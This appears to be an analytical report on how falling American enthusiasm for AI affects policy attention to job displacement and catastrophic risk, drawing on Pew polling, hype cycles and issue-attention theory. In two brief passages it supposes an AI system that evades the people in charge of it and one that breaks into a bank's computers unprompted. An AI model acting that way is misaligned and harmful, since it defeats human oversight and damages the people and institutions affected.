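# How shifts in public enthusiasm for AI affect policy attention to job displacement and catastrophic risk

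## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of everyday politics after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a publicly available chatbot, in November 2022. Governments have since held hearings on AI, passed laws about it and set up offices to study it. People worry in particular that AI may take over paid work and that it may cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. The American public does not much like the technology. If enthusiasm falls further, policymakers might neglect both dangers in favor of other issues, or they might give them more attention. As Signé (2026) observes in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, policymakers have limited time and resources, and only some problems get onto a government's agenda.

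### Terms

Public enthusiasm is how favourable and eager people are about AI. It is different from how powerful they think AI is and how much they think about it. Someone may hate AI because she thinks it is powerful, and someone who admires it may rarely think about it. In the United States, enthusiasm was low by the spring of 2026. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites one poll in which 26 percent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones, and another in which 10 percent of Americans were more excited than concerned.

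Policy attention is the time and effort that lawmakers and officials give an issue. Researchers measure it by counting speeches, hearings, bills, laws, budgets and offices. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, for example, records fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. But bills are easy to introduce, and nearly 100 of the 2024 bills became law, so counting bills can give a rather different impression of legislatures' attention to AI than counting laws.

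An agenda is the short list of issues that a government is seriously considering at a given time. This usage owes much to the political scientist John Kingdon, and Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes his 1985 definition for students. For example, *Agenda-setting*, a 2011 textbook chapter on the European Union, reports that the European Commission took up obesity in 2005 and published a consultation paper on it that December. The problem had been apparent for years, and health policy specialists had developed the issue without much public attention. The chapter therefore separates the political agenda from the media agenda (what the news covers) and the public agenda (what citizens find important). "Agenda" without an adjective usually means the political one.

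Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, regardless of their opinion on it. In an example from the political science site Good Authority, a pandemic can push immigration out of voters' minds even though nothing about immigration has changed.

Pollsters usually get at salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objected that the question mixes how important an issue is to a person with how far it is currently a problem. Wlezien's model keeps the two apart. Let *b* be the weight that a person gives an issue, where the weights for all issues add up to 1. Let *S* be what the person wants and *Q* what policy or circumstances deliver. In its simplest form, the degree to which the issue is an important problem is

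*b* × |*S* − *Q*|

and the "most important problem" is whichever issue has the largest product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter gives AI a weight of 0.1 and is 5 points away from the AI policy she wants, while the cost of living has a weight of 0.3 and is 4 points from where she would like it. The products are 0.5 and 1.2, and she names the cost of living. If prices then settle and the second distance shrinks to 1, its product drops to 0.3 and she names AI, though neither AI policy nor her view of it has moved. A change of wording does little to help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers about the most important "issue" still mostly reflect what people currently regard as a problem.

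The standard question may also be a poor measure of concern about dangers that lie mostly in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) noted in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* that few respondents ever named global warming in answer to it, but respondents showed much more concern when a new version asked about the world's future. A low rank for AI in such polls is therefore weak evidence that people don't care what it may do later.

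Job displacement occurs when workers lose jobs or tasks because AI does the work instead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock and eliminating jobs, including his own. If that happened, AI would have displaced Theusch even if he found other work the following week and the economy as a whole gained jobs.

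Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or an irreversible loss of human control, through misuse or through its own behaviour. One of McGuire's examples is a model that guides someone with no training in biology through engineering a dangerous virus, which is a risk from misuse. A system that evades the people supposed to be in charge of it creates a risk through its own behaviour. A catastrophic risk can be serious before anyone is harmed, whereas displaced workers have already been harmed and can tell legislators about it.

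### How opinion, salience and attention come apart

An American voter might dislike AI and want less of it, but when a pollster asks what concerns her, she mentions nine other things first, including her rent, her mother's care and the local schools. Her state might pass five AI laws that same year.

An issue can rank low among voters' priorities and still get attention from a legislature. Voters rank issues against each other, so some must rank low. A legislature divides its work among committees and handles many subjects in a session, so a bill may need only a few members who care about it and no determined opponents.

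National figures are similar. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. (This is an imperfect measure of enthusiasm, since a person can be eager for AI and still want it to come more slowly.) About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control. In October AP-NORC asked which issues mattered most to people's votes in the coming congressional elections. Respondents could name several, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% named AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living and 69% for health care. McGuire noted that earlier in the year AI did not appear at all in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the long-running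 American poll that uses the standard question.

State legislators were still busy with AI. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 159 AI laws in 46 states during 2025 and another 109 in 29 states by July 1, 2026. In each period, states that passed any AI laws averaged between three and four, so the imaginary voter's five is close to typical. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (January 2026) described AI as arguably the biggest issue for state lawmakers over the previous two years.

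These counts measure attention to AI in general, not to job displacement or catastrophic risk specifically. The trends Brennen identifies in the 2026 laws concern companion chatbots (programs that act as a user's friend or partner), data centres and consumer protection. None concerns job loss, although protecting workers is among the public's top priorities for AI policy. Laws on frontier models, the most capable systems, relate more closely to catastrophic risk. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and by July 2026 only Illinois was poised to follow that year.

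### The claim under test

The claim is that a fall in public enthusiasm for AI would reduce policy attention both to job displacement and to catastrophic risk. As an argument it runs as follows:

1. Policymakers attend to AI's effects in step with how salient AI is to the public and how powerful people think it is.
2. A fall in enthusiasm lowers that salience or that perceived power.
3. Nothing else holds attention to job displacement and catastrophic risk in place.
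4. Therefore, a fall in enthusiasm would reduce attention to both.

Premises 1 and 2 give a cause for policy attention to decline. Premise 3 rules out anything that might counteract that cause, such as a permanent office, a statute with deadlines, or a trade union that keeps raising the subject. Without premise 3, the argument shows at most that one support for attention has weakened. Premise 3 must also hold for each danger separately, so the argument might succeed for catastrophic risk and fail for job displacement, or the reverse.

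Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. If people lose enthusiasm for AI because they now find it frightening, they may well think about it more than before and consider it no less powerful, which would make the premise false. Or they may decide that AI is weaker than they had supposed and talk about it constantly, as they might after a stock market crash. Salience would then have risen while perceived power fell, and premise 1 doesn't settle whether policymakers would follow salience or perceived power.

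*Bubble Politics*, an essay on AI policy that Leicht published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, makes a closely related argument. Leicht expects AI to keep advancing but thinks the reputation of the people who advise governments about it is fragile. Most specialists in frontier AI earned their standing by being right that progress would be faster than expected. But investors have bet on futures that cannot all come true, and as some of those bets fail, nervous holders may sell and the public may conclude that a bubble has burst. Policymakers would then hold the specialists' boldest forecasts against them. Leicht thinks policy on catastrophic risk is badly placed to survive this, because the case for it often depends on a belief in very rapid progress and because it lacks a base of support on either the right, which objects to regulation, or the left, which doubts that progress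 will be so fast.

This mechanism is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Leicht reports that policymakers were asking many questions about whether GPT-5 was a flop. Officials had evidently noticed a disappointing release, but this doesn't show that they dropped anything because of it, and Leicht acknowledges that the whole sequence may never occur. The mechanism also supports at most half of the conclusion, because Leicht expects a burst bubble to make anti-AI populism more attractive to politicians, which would be unlikely to make them talk less about lost jobs.

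### The rival claim

The rival view is that a fall in enthusiasm raises attention to AI's harms. People who have turned against a technology are quicker to blame it, which gives politicians a reason to campaign on its harms. McGuire comes close to this position and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. McGuire argues that AI is already unpopular, and that as its disruptions affect voters personally, public pressure will make the near absence of federal regulation untenable. In this account, arguments about productivity will not comfort Americans who lose their livelihoods. McGuire sees early signs of this pressure in the volume of state bills and in the call by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction until strong regulations are in place.

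McGuire's forecast involves two causes, low public enthusiasm for AI and job losses. Politicians would probably respond to mass job losses from AI even if the public had liked AI beforehand, so a surge of attention in 2028 would not be enough to show that low enthusiasm had caused it. It is also unclear which harms would get more attention. A Quinnipiac University poll cited by EconoTimes found that 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Brennen counted 28 state laws on data centres in the first half of 2026. Voters' dislike of AI may lead only to laws about electricity bills.

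Public enthusiasm for AI can fall for different reasons. People may stop believing that AI is as powerful as its promoters promised, which is the case Leicht has in mind. They may believe in that power and resent it, which is McGuire's case. Or they may simply stop thinking about AI. There is no obvious reason why policymakers should react to all three in the same way.

### AI in public life since November 2022

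Evidence for either claim has to fit the following sequence of events.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months.
- May 2023: The heads of several leading AI companies sign a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
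- Autumn 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with most of its provisions due to apply two years later.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order. Technology shares fall sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- July 2025: The US Senate rejects a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
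- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, and talk of an AI bubble grows.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order that creates a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House publishes a framework for federal legislation that would override state AI laws while supporting measures on child safety.
- April 2026: Leading American laboratories are by now keeping their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse, as McGuire notes.
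- Spring 2026: European negotiators agree to simplify parts of the AI Act before most of it takes effect, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).
- July 2026: By this date, Brennen reports, the Trump administration has itself restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national-security grounds.
- September 2026: Leaders of frontier AI companies call for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Trump resists, citing competition with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report.
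- November 2026: Americans vote in congressional elections after a campaign in which data centres figured prominently in major races.

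## Three ways public enthusiasm for AI can fall

Premise 2 is that when enthusiasm for AI falls, people either think about AI less or come to think it is less powerful. Whether they do depends on why they became less enthusiastic.

Public enthusiasm for AI can fall through disappointment, hostility or loss of interest. People are disappointed when they come to think AI does less than its promoters promised. An office manager might buy an AI system to answer customers' emails, for example, and then spend her afternoons correcting its replies. People become hostile when they come to think AI is harmful or unwelcome, often while believing it is powerful. A translator may resent a chatbot because it translates well enough that his clients stop calling. People lose interest when they stop thinking about AI, whatever they believe about it. Few people have any feelings about the software that reads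 handwritten addresses on envelopes, although it works very well.

| Kind of fall | Belief in AI's power | AI's prominence | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | Falls | May rise at first, then probably falls | True |
| Hostility | Stays the same or rises | Stays the same or rises | False |
| Loss of interest | Stays the same | Falls | True |

These are tendencies, and one person can have two reasons at once. The translator may think the chatbot's work is poor and still resent the clients who accept it.

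### Two countries with the same poll result

Suppose the share of people who are more excited than concerned about AI falls from 18% to 9% in each of two countries. In the first, people have tried AI and think it does not work. Firms have scrapped their chatbots, and a hospital has withdrawn a diagnostic system that missed tumours. In the second, people think AI works too well. Call centres have closed, and an AI system has broken into a bank's computers without anyone telling it to. A pollster who asked only about excitement and concern would report the same result in both countries.

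A legislator in the first country will hear from constituents who want refunds, penalties for false advertising and an end to public spending on AI. If she proposes requiring companies to get a licence before training very capable models, her colleagues may ask why the country needs protection from a technology that fails at simple tasks like booking a train ticket. In the second country, constituents want help for displaced workers and restraints on developers, and the same bill may seem too weak. Enthusiasm has fallen equally in both countries, but premise 2 is true only in the first.

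Loss of interest is even harder to see in such a poll. Pollsters ask everyone in the sample, so people who haven't thought about AI for a year must still pick an answer, and they may well pick the one they would have given a year earlier. The figure could therefore stay the same even if the whole country lost interest in AI.

### The American series

The percentages in the example come from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked American adults since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Respondents can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

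| Survey | More excited (%) | Equally both (%) | More concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 |
| December 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 |
| July–August 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 |
| August 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently. It first explained that AI programs learn tasks that people usually do, such as recognising speech, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The small change between 2021 and 2022 may therefore be partly due to the wording.

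Most of the movement came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the question wording was the same in both surveys. Concern rose by 14 points, while excitement fell by 5 and the middle group shrank by 10, so the change was mainly ambivalent people becoming worried. The first survey took place within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. By the second, millions of people had used it, and prominent researchers and executives had publicly warned of extinction. Pew's figures can't be used to tell which of these mattered more. Excitement has stayed between 9% and 11% since 2023, and those differences could be noise because the latest survey has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

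National opinion has stayed flat, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same years. Only 8% of the older group were more excited than concerned in 2026, so they moved toward the middle rather than to enthusiasm. Young adults, most of whom use chatbots, have also become more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

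Pew's question doesn't record why people feel as they do. The answer "more concerned than excited" covers people who are concerned that AI gives bad medical advice and people who are concerned that it will design a virus. It also covers both people who worry a great deal and people who have only just been reminded of the subject.

### Which kind of fall the Americans had

Other questions in Pew's surveys help distinguish the explanations, and the answers fit poorly with a loss of interest. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026. People are also using AI more. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Pew found 49% of adults use chatbots and 40% expected AI to make society worse.

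The question about having heard of AI is an imperfect test of current interest, because someone who read a lot about AI in 2024 and has ignored it since can truthfully answer "a lot" in 2026. The share also rose by only one point between June 2025 and February 2026, though it can hardly keep climbing at its earlier rate. But loss of interest is very unlikely for 2022 and 2023, when enthusiasm fell most.

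Perhaps the people who first noticed AI in 2023 were simply more nervous than those who already followed it. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* contains the figures needed to check this. In December 2022, 31% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mostly concerned, as were 39% of those who had heard a little. By the following summer the well-informed group had grown from 26% to 33% of adults. If the newcomers had come from the group that had heard a little, with that group's typical views, and nobody had changed their mind, concern among the well informed would have been about

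(26 × 31% + 7 × 39%) / 33 ≈ 33%

In fact it was 47%. Many people who already knew about AI must have become more worried about it.

Disappointment is a more plausible reason for enthusiasm to fall, and a June 2025 survey came close to measuring it. Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults who had heard of AI whether people had made it out to be a bigger deal than it really is, a smaller deal, or about what it is. Only 22% chose "bigger", while 38% chose "smaller" and 38% thought the descriptions were about right. Even the 22% probably overestimates disappointment, since some of these people never believed the promises.

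The reasons people gave for their worries were similar. In the same survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and Pew asked about half of that group to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships, mainly by making people dependent or lazy. Another 17% mentioned loss of human control, 11% misuse and 9% job loss. Only 3% mentioned AI's mistakes, and 6% called it unproven or untrustworthy. A parent who fears that her children will stop thinking because a chatbot does it for them probably believes that the chatbot is capable.

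Disappointment is more likely to show up among people who rated AI's *benefits* as low, but it was a minority view there too. Of those Pew asked for a reason, 8% said AI was unproven or that they didn't trust it, and 3% mentioned mistakes, compared with 27% who mentioned dependence and laziness.

So the fall in American enthusiasm looks mostly like hostility. The evidence is incomplete, because Pew did not ask in 2023, when enthusiasm fell, whether AI was being made out to be a bigger deal than it really is. It asked in 2025, two months before the release of GPT-5 and the talk of a bubble that followed. Still, if disappointment had caused much of the fall, there would probably be more of it in the 2025 survey.

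### Gartner's hype cycle

Business commentary often assumes that disappointment comes to every new technology in its turn. The main source of this idea is the hype cycle, a diagram that the consulting firm Gartner publishes for many fields. Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of the firm's AI report, comes with an explanation of the five phases:

1. Innovation trigger: a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
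2. Peak of inflated expectations: use grows, but there is more hype than proof.
3. Trough of disillusionment: excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. Slope of enlightenment: early adopters see some benefits, and others learn how to use the technology.
5. Plateau of productivity: the technology becomes mainstream.

In Gartner's hype cycle diagram, expectations for an innovation rise steeply, fall, and then partly recover. Gartner thinks an innovation often takes three to five years to complete the cycle, and that some never do. In 2025, Gartner placed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the trough, the low point after the fall (BigDATAwire, 2025).

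Gartner's curve has its shape fixed in advance, whereas a plot of measured data, such as monthly visits to ChatGPT's website, may have no peak. Analysts decide where on the curve to put each technology. They draw on surveys and conversations with clients, but Gartner says that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact. A position in the trough therefore reflects a judgement about business customers rather than a measurement of how the public feels.

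Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026), in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, looked for the trough in public data. They expected disillusionment with generative AI to make investment stall and interest fade. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an account from the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, lists their indicators as venture capital, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage around the world. Overall, these pointed to growth. Venture investment in generative AI kept rising while overall venture funding slowed. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which the researchers thought might reflect university holidays, and recovered as companies released better models. News coverage fluctuated but did not collapse.

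The researchers call their study exploratory, and its indicators are better at detecting some kinds of fall than others. A decline in searches and visits would be good evidence of lost interest, and a decline in investment would be good evidence that investors were disappointed. The indicators would hardly detect hostility, because people who are angry about AI also search for news about it, and a student who thinks chatbots are ruining her education may still use one every day. In the United States, excitement about AI dropped by a third during the period in which the researchers found a boom.

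Some businesses are disappointed with AI. Gartner (2026) expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Gartner also says that concern about generative AI has shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money, so a manager can cancel a project because it costs too much without thinking that AI is weak. More than 60% of organisations expected to deploy agents within two years, and 17% had already done so.

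### Hype and disappointment in the newspapers

Newspapers might set the public up for disappointment by spreading hype about AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded each article for the benefits and drawbacks it mentioned, for grandiose expectations of AI, and for complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations.

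Most articles contained neither grandiose expectations of AI nor complaints that it fell short, but the complaints were considerably more common. Over half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no one with a stake.

Vicsek and colleagues count a period as one of hype only if grandiose language is prominent and coverage is increasing. In the year they studied, grandiose language was not prominent, and coverage was arguably not increasing. Coverage in the three papers grew from about 2016, peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. It has therefore had two peaks so far, while Gartner's diagram shows only one.

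This year is relevant to premise 2 as an example of mild disappointment. AI was less prominent than before, and journalists dwelt on its limits. Five of the 208 articles mentioned fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. We would expect this if premise 2 were true, but a single year in three newspapers can't show that disappointment was the cause.

Public excitement, however, was higher in Pew's November 2021 survey, in the middle of this period, than in any other survey in the series. It then fell as coverage surged and AI systems improved. Journalists can evidently be disappointed in AI when their readers are not, and public enthusiasm can fall while AI becomes more prominent.

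### Criticism that depends on hype

The coverage after ChatGPT included many warnings, which some scholars regard as another form of hype. The best-known version of this view comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, who calls the phenomenon "criti-hype" and was interviewed about it for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. As *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises the argument, critics often exaggerate what a technology can do because that makes its dangers look larger. They accept the promoters' claims about what the product can do but judge it harmful.

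*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), an article on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition systems to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But it is doubtful that such systems can read emotions at all. A law addressing his worry would do nothing for a job applicant rejected by a useless system, and it might help the makers sell the product to employers by treating it as effective.

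If people are hostile to AI because they believe its promoters' claims, their hostility can turn into disappointment when they stop believing those claims. Voters who fear AI only because its makers call it all-powerful would then stop fearing it. Premise 2 could therefore still hold, since hostility would keep AI's dangers prominent only as long as the hype lasted.

Whether a particular warning is exaggerated depends on what the technology can do, which Vinsel's argument does not establish. *As the AI Bubble Deflates* (Duarte, 2024) describes research that treats talk of existential risk as another form of hype. That would be fair if the expected capabilities never arrived, but a warning that turns out to be accurate was not hype. People can also be hostile to AI without believing it is powerful. Merkley's critics are hostile to emotion recognition because they think it doesn't work. Bad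 systems can still displace workers, as when an employer replaces a clerk with one.

### A crash while AI keeps improving

If AI shares lost half their value while laboratories kept releasing better models, the fall in enthusiasm would not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. Investors would be disappointed, and savers who lost money might be hostile. Few people would lose interest at first, because the crash would be front-page news.

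The crash of internet companies after 2000 is the obvious precedent. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* recalls that the NASDAQ index, which includes many technology companies, rose fivefold between 1995 and March 2000, then lost 78% of its value by late 2002. The same media that had celebrated the boom began reporting on failure, greed and fraud. But the internet kept growing, and people who had concluded from share prices that it was a fad were wrong.

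People may therefore draw conclusions from a crash that the evidence doesn't support. In *Blinded by the Hype*, Vinsel and Funk advise readers to judge technologies such as AI by the harsh verdict of the market and ignore the news. Customers' willingness to pay is indeed better evidence than a press release. But a share price reflects the profits that investors expect a company to keep, and these can vanish even when the technology is strong, because competition drives prices down or computing costs too much. Technology shares fell in January 2025, for example, after DeepSeek released a capable new model.

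Much of the public might nonetheless decide that AI had been a fraud. Belief in its power would fall while its actual power rose, and premise 2 would be true for as long as the mistake lasted. It is hard to say how long that would be, but people who use AI at work would probably correct themselves within months, while politicians who had publicly called it a scam might take longer. Until then, policy on catastrophic risk would be especially vulnerable, for the reasons Leicht gave.

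### The likeliest kind of fall as of December 2026

People have said before that the AI boom was ending. *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024) described the bubble in August as already slowly deflating, and Duarte wrote a month later that it might be starting to leak. Pew also surveyed Americans that August and found them almost exactly as excited and as concerned about AI as a year earlier.

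Since then AI has mostly exceeded expectations. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Even Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

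Forecasts have a more mixed record over shorter periods and among people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The only bad miss was on Cybench, another benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

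Most people did not expect AI to be this capable, so widespread disappointment with its abilities is unlikely for now. People who expected more could still be disappointed. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. If investors who shared their optimism lost confidence, the burst bubble that Leicht described could spread disappointment to everyone else.

The public may eventually lose interest in AI, as it does with other problems in Anthony Downs's account of how public attention rises and fades. There is little sign of this yet, though Pew's questions would be slow to reveal it. Voters are fighting data centres and most adults told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, so a further fall in enthusiasm would most likely take the form of hostility, in which case premise 2 is false.

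This kind of fall might barely change the share of enthusiasts, because only 9% of American adults are still more excited than concerned about AI. Hostility could grow far more among the 37% who are equally excited and concerned.

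## How attention to a problem rises and fades in government

The public can tire of a problem before anyone solves it, although people who are hostile to AI will probably keep thinking about it for a while. Governments can also keep working on a problem after the public has forgotten it. Political scientists have studied both patterns since the early 1970s, mostly in environmental policy. Their theories bear on premise 1, that policymakers' attention follows the public's, and premise 3, that nothing else sustains policymakers' attention.

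### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Around 1970 Americans became much more interested in the quality of their environment. Their attitudes had changed far faster than the environment itself, as the economist Anthony Downs pointed out in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He thought the explanation lay in a cycle through which public attention to most domestic problems passes. It has five stages:

1. Pre-problem stage: Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when people finally notice.
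2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: Dramatic events, or something else, make the public suddenly aware of the problem, and people are confident that society can solve it soon. Congress passed a burst of environmental laws between 1967 and 1974, according to Guber (2012), in *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse*, a chapter written with Christopher Bosso.
3. Realising the cost: People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice, partly because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars produce smog, but millions of people like being able to drive.
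4. Gradual decline: Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others are bored. By this time the public is usually discovering some other problem, which has the advantage of being new.
5. Post-problem stage: The problem gets little attention except for occasional revivals. But the institutions and programs that the government created in the meantime almost always survive, so the problem gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

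Downs used "euphoric enthusiasm" to mean confidence that society can solve a problem, which is different from liking a technology. A voter who hates chatbots but believes that a new law will save everyone's job is euphoric in this sense. She may lose faith in the law without liking chatbots any better.

The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints part of Downs's essay, compares his cycle with Gartner's hype cycle. The curves have similar shapes, but Gartner's shows expectations of a technology, while Downs's shows attention to a problem. Expectations of AI could therefore collapse just as concern about its harms peaked.

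The cycle suggests that attention to AI's harms will eventually fade whether or not people like AI, because they will learn what the remedies cost and newer problems will draw their attention. It therefore doesn't directly show what happens when public enthusiasm for AI falls.

AI also differs from problems such as poverty and malnutrition, which Downs said had been worse before the public noticed them. AI systems are becoming more capable every year, so the risk of a catastrophe, and perhaps the number of displaced workers, could be much greater after the public loses interest than when it first became alarmed.

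### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. Those that do generally meet three conditions, at least to some degree:

1. A minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The minority is usually less than 15% of the population.
2. The arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority.
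3. The problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting.

At present, job displacement meets all three of Downs's conditions for fading attention fairly well. Downs lists unemployment among the problems that only a minority suffers from. If an insurance company replaces forty claims clerks with an AI system, forty households are worse off, while the shareholders gain and thousands of customers may pay slightly less. Television coverage of this would also be dull, particularly if the company stops hiring rather than sacking anyone. Attention is therefore likely to fade if displacement stays at this level.

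If AI took over much office work, the share of the population that suffers could rise above 15%, and many others would expect to be next. Downs counted people who suffer from a problem, but people who fear losing their jobs may follow news about AI as closely as people who have lost theirs.

Catastrophic risk fits Downs's condition less well. No minority suffers from the catastrophe, because it has not happened, and if it did, it might affect everyone. But Downs's reason for the condition was that most people do not suffer directly enough to keep their minds on the problem, which applies even more strongly when nobody is suffering yet.

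The condition about benefits is partly met. Half of American adults use chatbots, and the companies that develop the most capable AI models are powerful. However, a rule that applied only to those models might barely affect ordinary users, whereas a serious attempt to reduce smog would have restricted driving. A general slowdown in AI development would be more like restricting driving.

The condition that the problem be unexciting fits catastrophic risk worst, since few subjects are more exciting than human extinction. But excitement can wear off. Downs observed that interest in the causes of the 1960s urban riots dropped sharply once television stopped showing riots every night. People may also stop listening to warnings about extinction if they hear one every few months and never see anything happen.

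### What happened to government organisations after the peak

Downs relied on his impressions of public opinion and wrote much less about how governments respond. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that he left it unclear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If they realise it beforehand, the government may never act. If they realise it afterwards, an agency with a staff and a budget already exists, and it will not close just because the public loses interest.

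Peters and Hogwood looked for cycles in the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They went through the official government manual and recorded 2,071 changes of three kinds:

- Initiation: the government sets up a completely new organisation.
- Succession: it replaces an organisation with one or more others that deal with similar problems or serve similar people.
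- Termination: it abolishes an organisation and puts nothing in its place.

In one respect, this is a better measure of attention than spending. Creating an agency takes an explicit decision, often a law, while a welfare budget can grow simply because more people qualify. But the measure misses policy changes inside an organisation. The Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, greatly changed its approach to the environment without significantly changing its structure.

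Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Commerce and agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, and welfare and transportation in the 1960s. Some peaks were much sharper than others. Two thirds of all the changes in environmental organisations came in the 1970s, while natural resources had 26% of its changes in the 1930s and 29% in the 1970s.

Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with public concern, which they measured using answers to the "most important problem" question in 79 Gallup polls. In seven of the twelve policy areas that came up in the answers, organisational change peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four, including the environment, it peaked in the following decade, and in welfare it peaked before public concern did.

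This gives premise 1 only a little support. An agency founded in 1971 and a wave of public concern in 1978 would count as simultaneous, although the concern could not have caused the agency. The match was also weaker for new organisations alone. In economic policy, housing and welfare, their creation peaked in the decade before public concern did.

What happened after the peaks matters more for premise 3. The table gives the number of changes of each kind. (The terminations are what remains after subtracting the other two kinds from the totals.)

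| Policy area | Initiations | Successions | Terminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 786 | 973 | 312 |
| Agriculture | 49 | 114 | 9 |
| Commerce | 100 | 160 | 44 |
| Environment | 15 | 7 | 11 |

Overall, the government replaced organisations about three times as often as it abolished them outright. In commerce, half of the new organisations date from the 1930s, and 76% of the changes in the 1940s were successions. These figures probably understate how well organisations survive, because the last two columns don't count organisations that continued unchanged after their creation.

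The environment, Downs's own example, is an exception. Terminations there outnumbered successions and were almost as common as new organisations. But the numbers are small, and an advisory board counts as much as a large agency. The peak also came at the very end of the period, so there was little time to see what followed.

Peters and Hogwood also found that, across five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's view that a problem never quite returns to obscurity. Some of this increase arises because their decades differ in length, with the "1930s" beginning in March 1933 and the "1970s" running until the middle of 1982. The number of changes per year in welfare organisations roughly doubled, from 1.0 before the 1960s to 2.0 afterwards, but in transportation it fell from 2.2 to 1.8.

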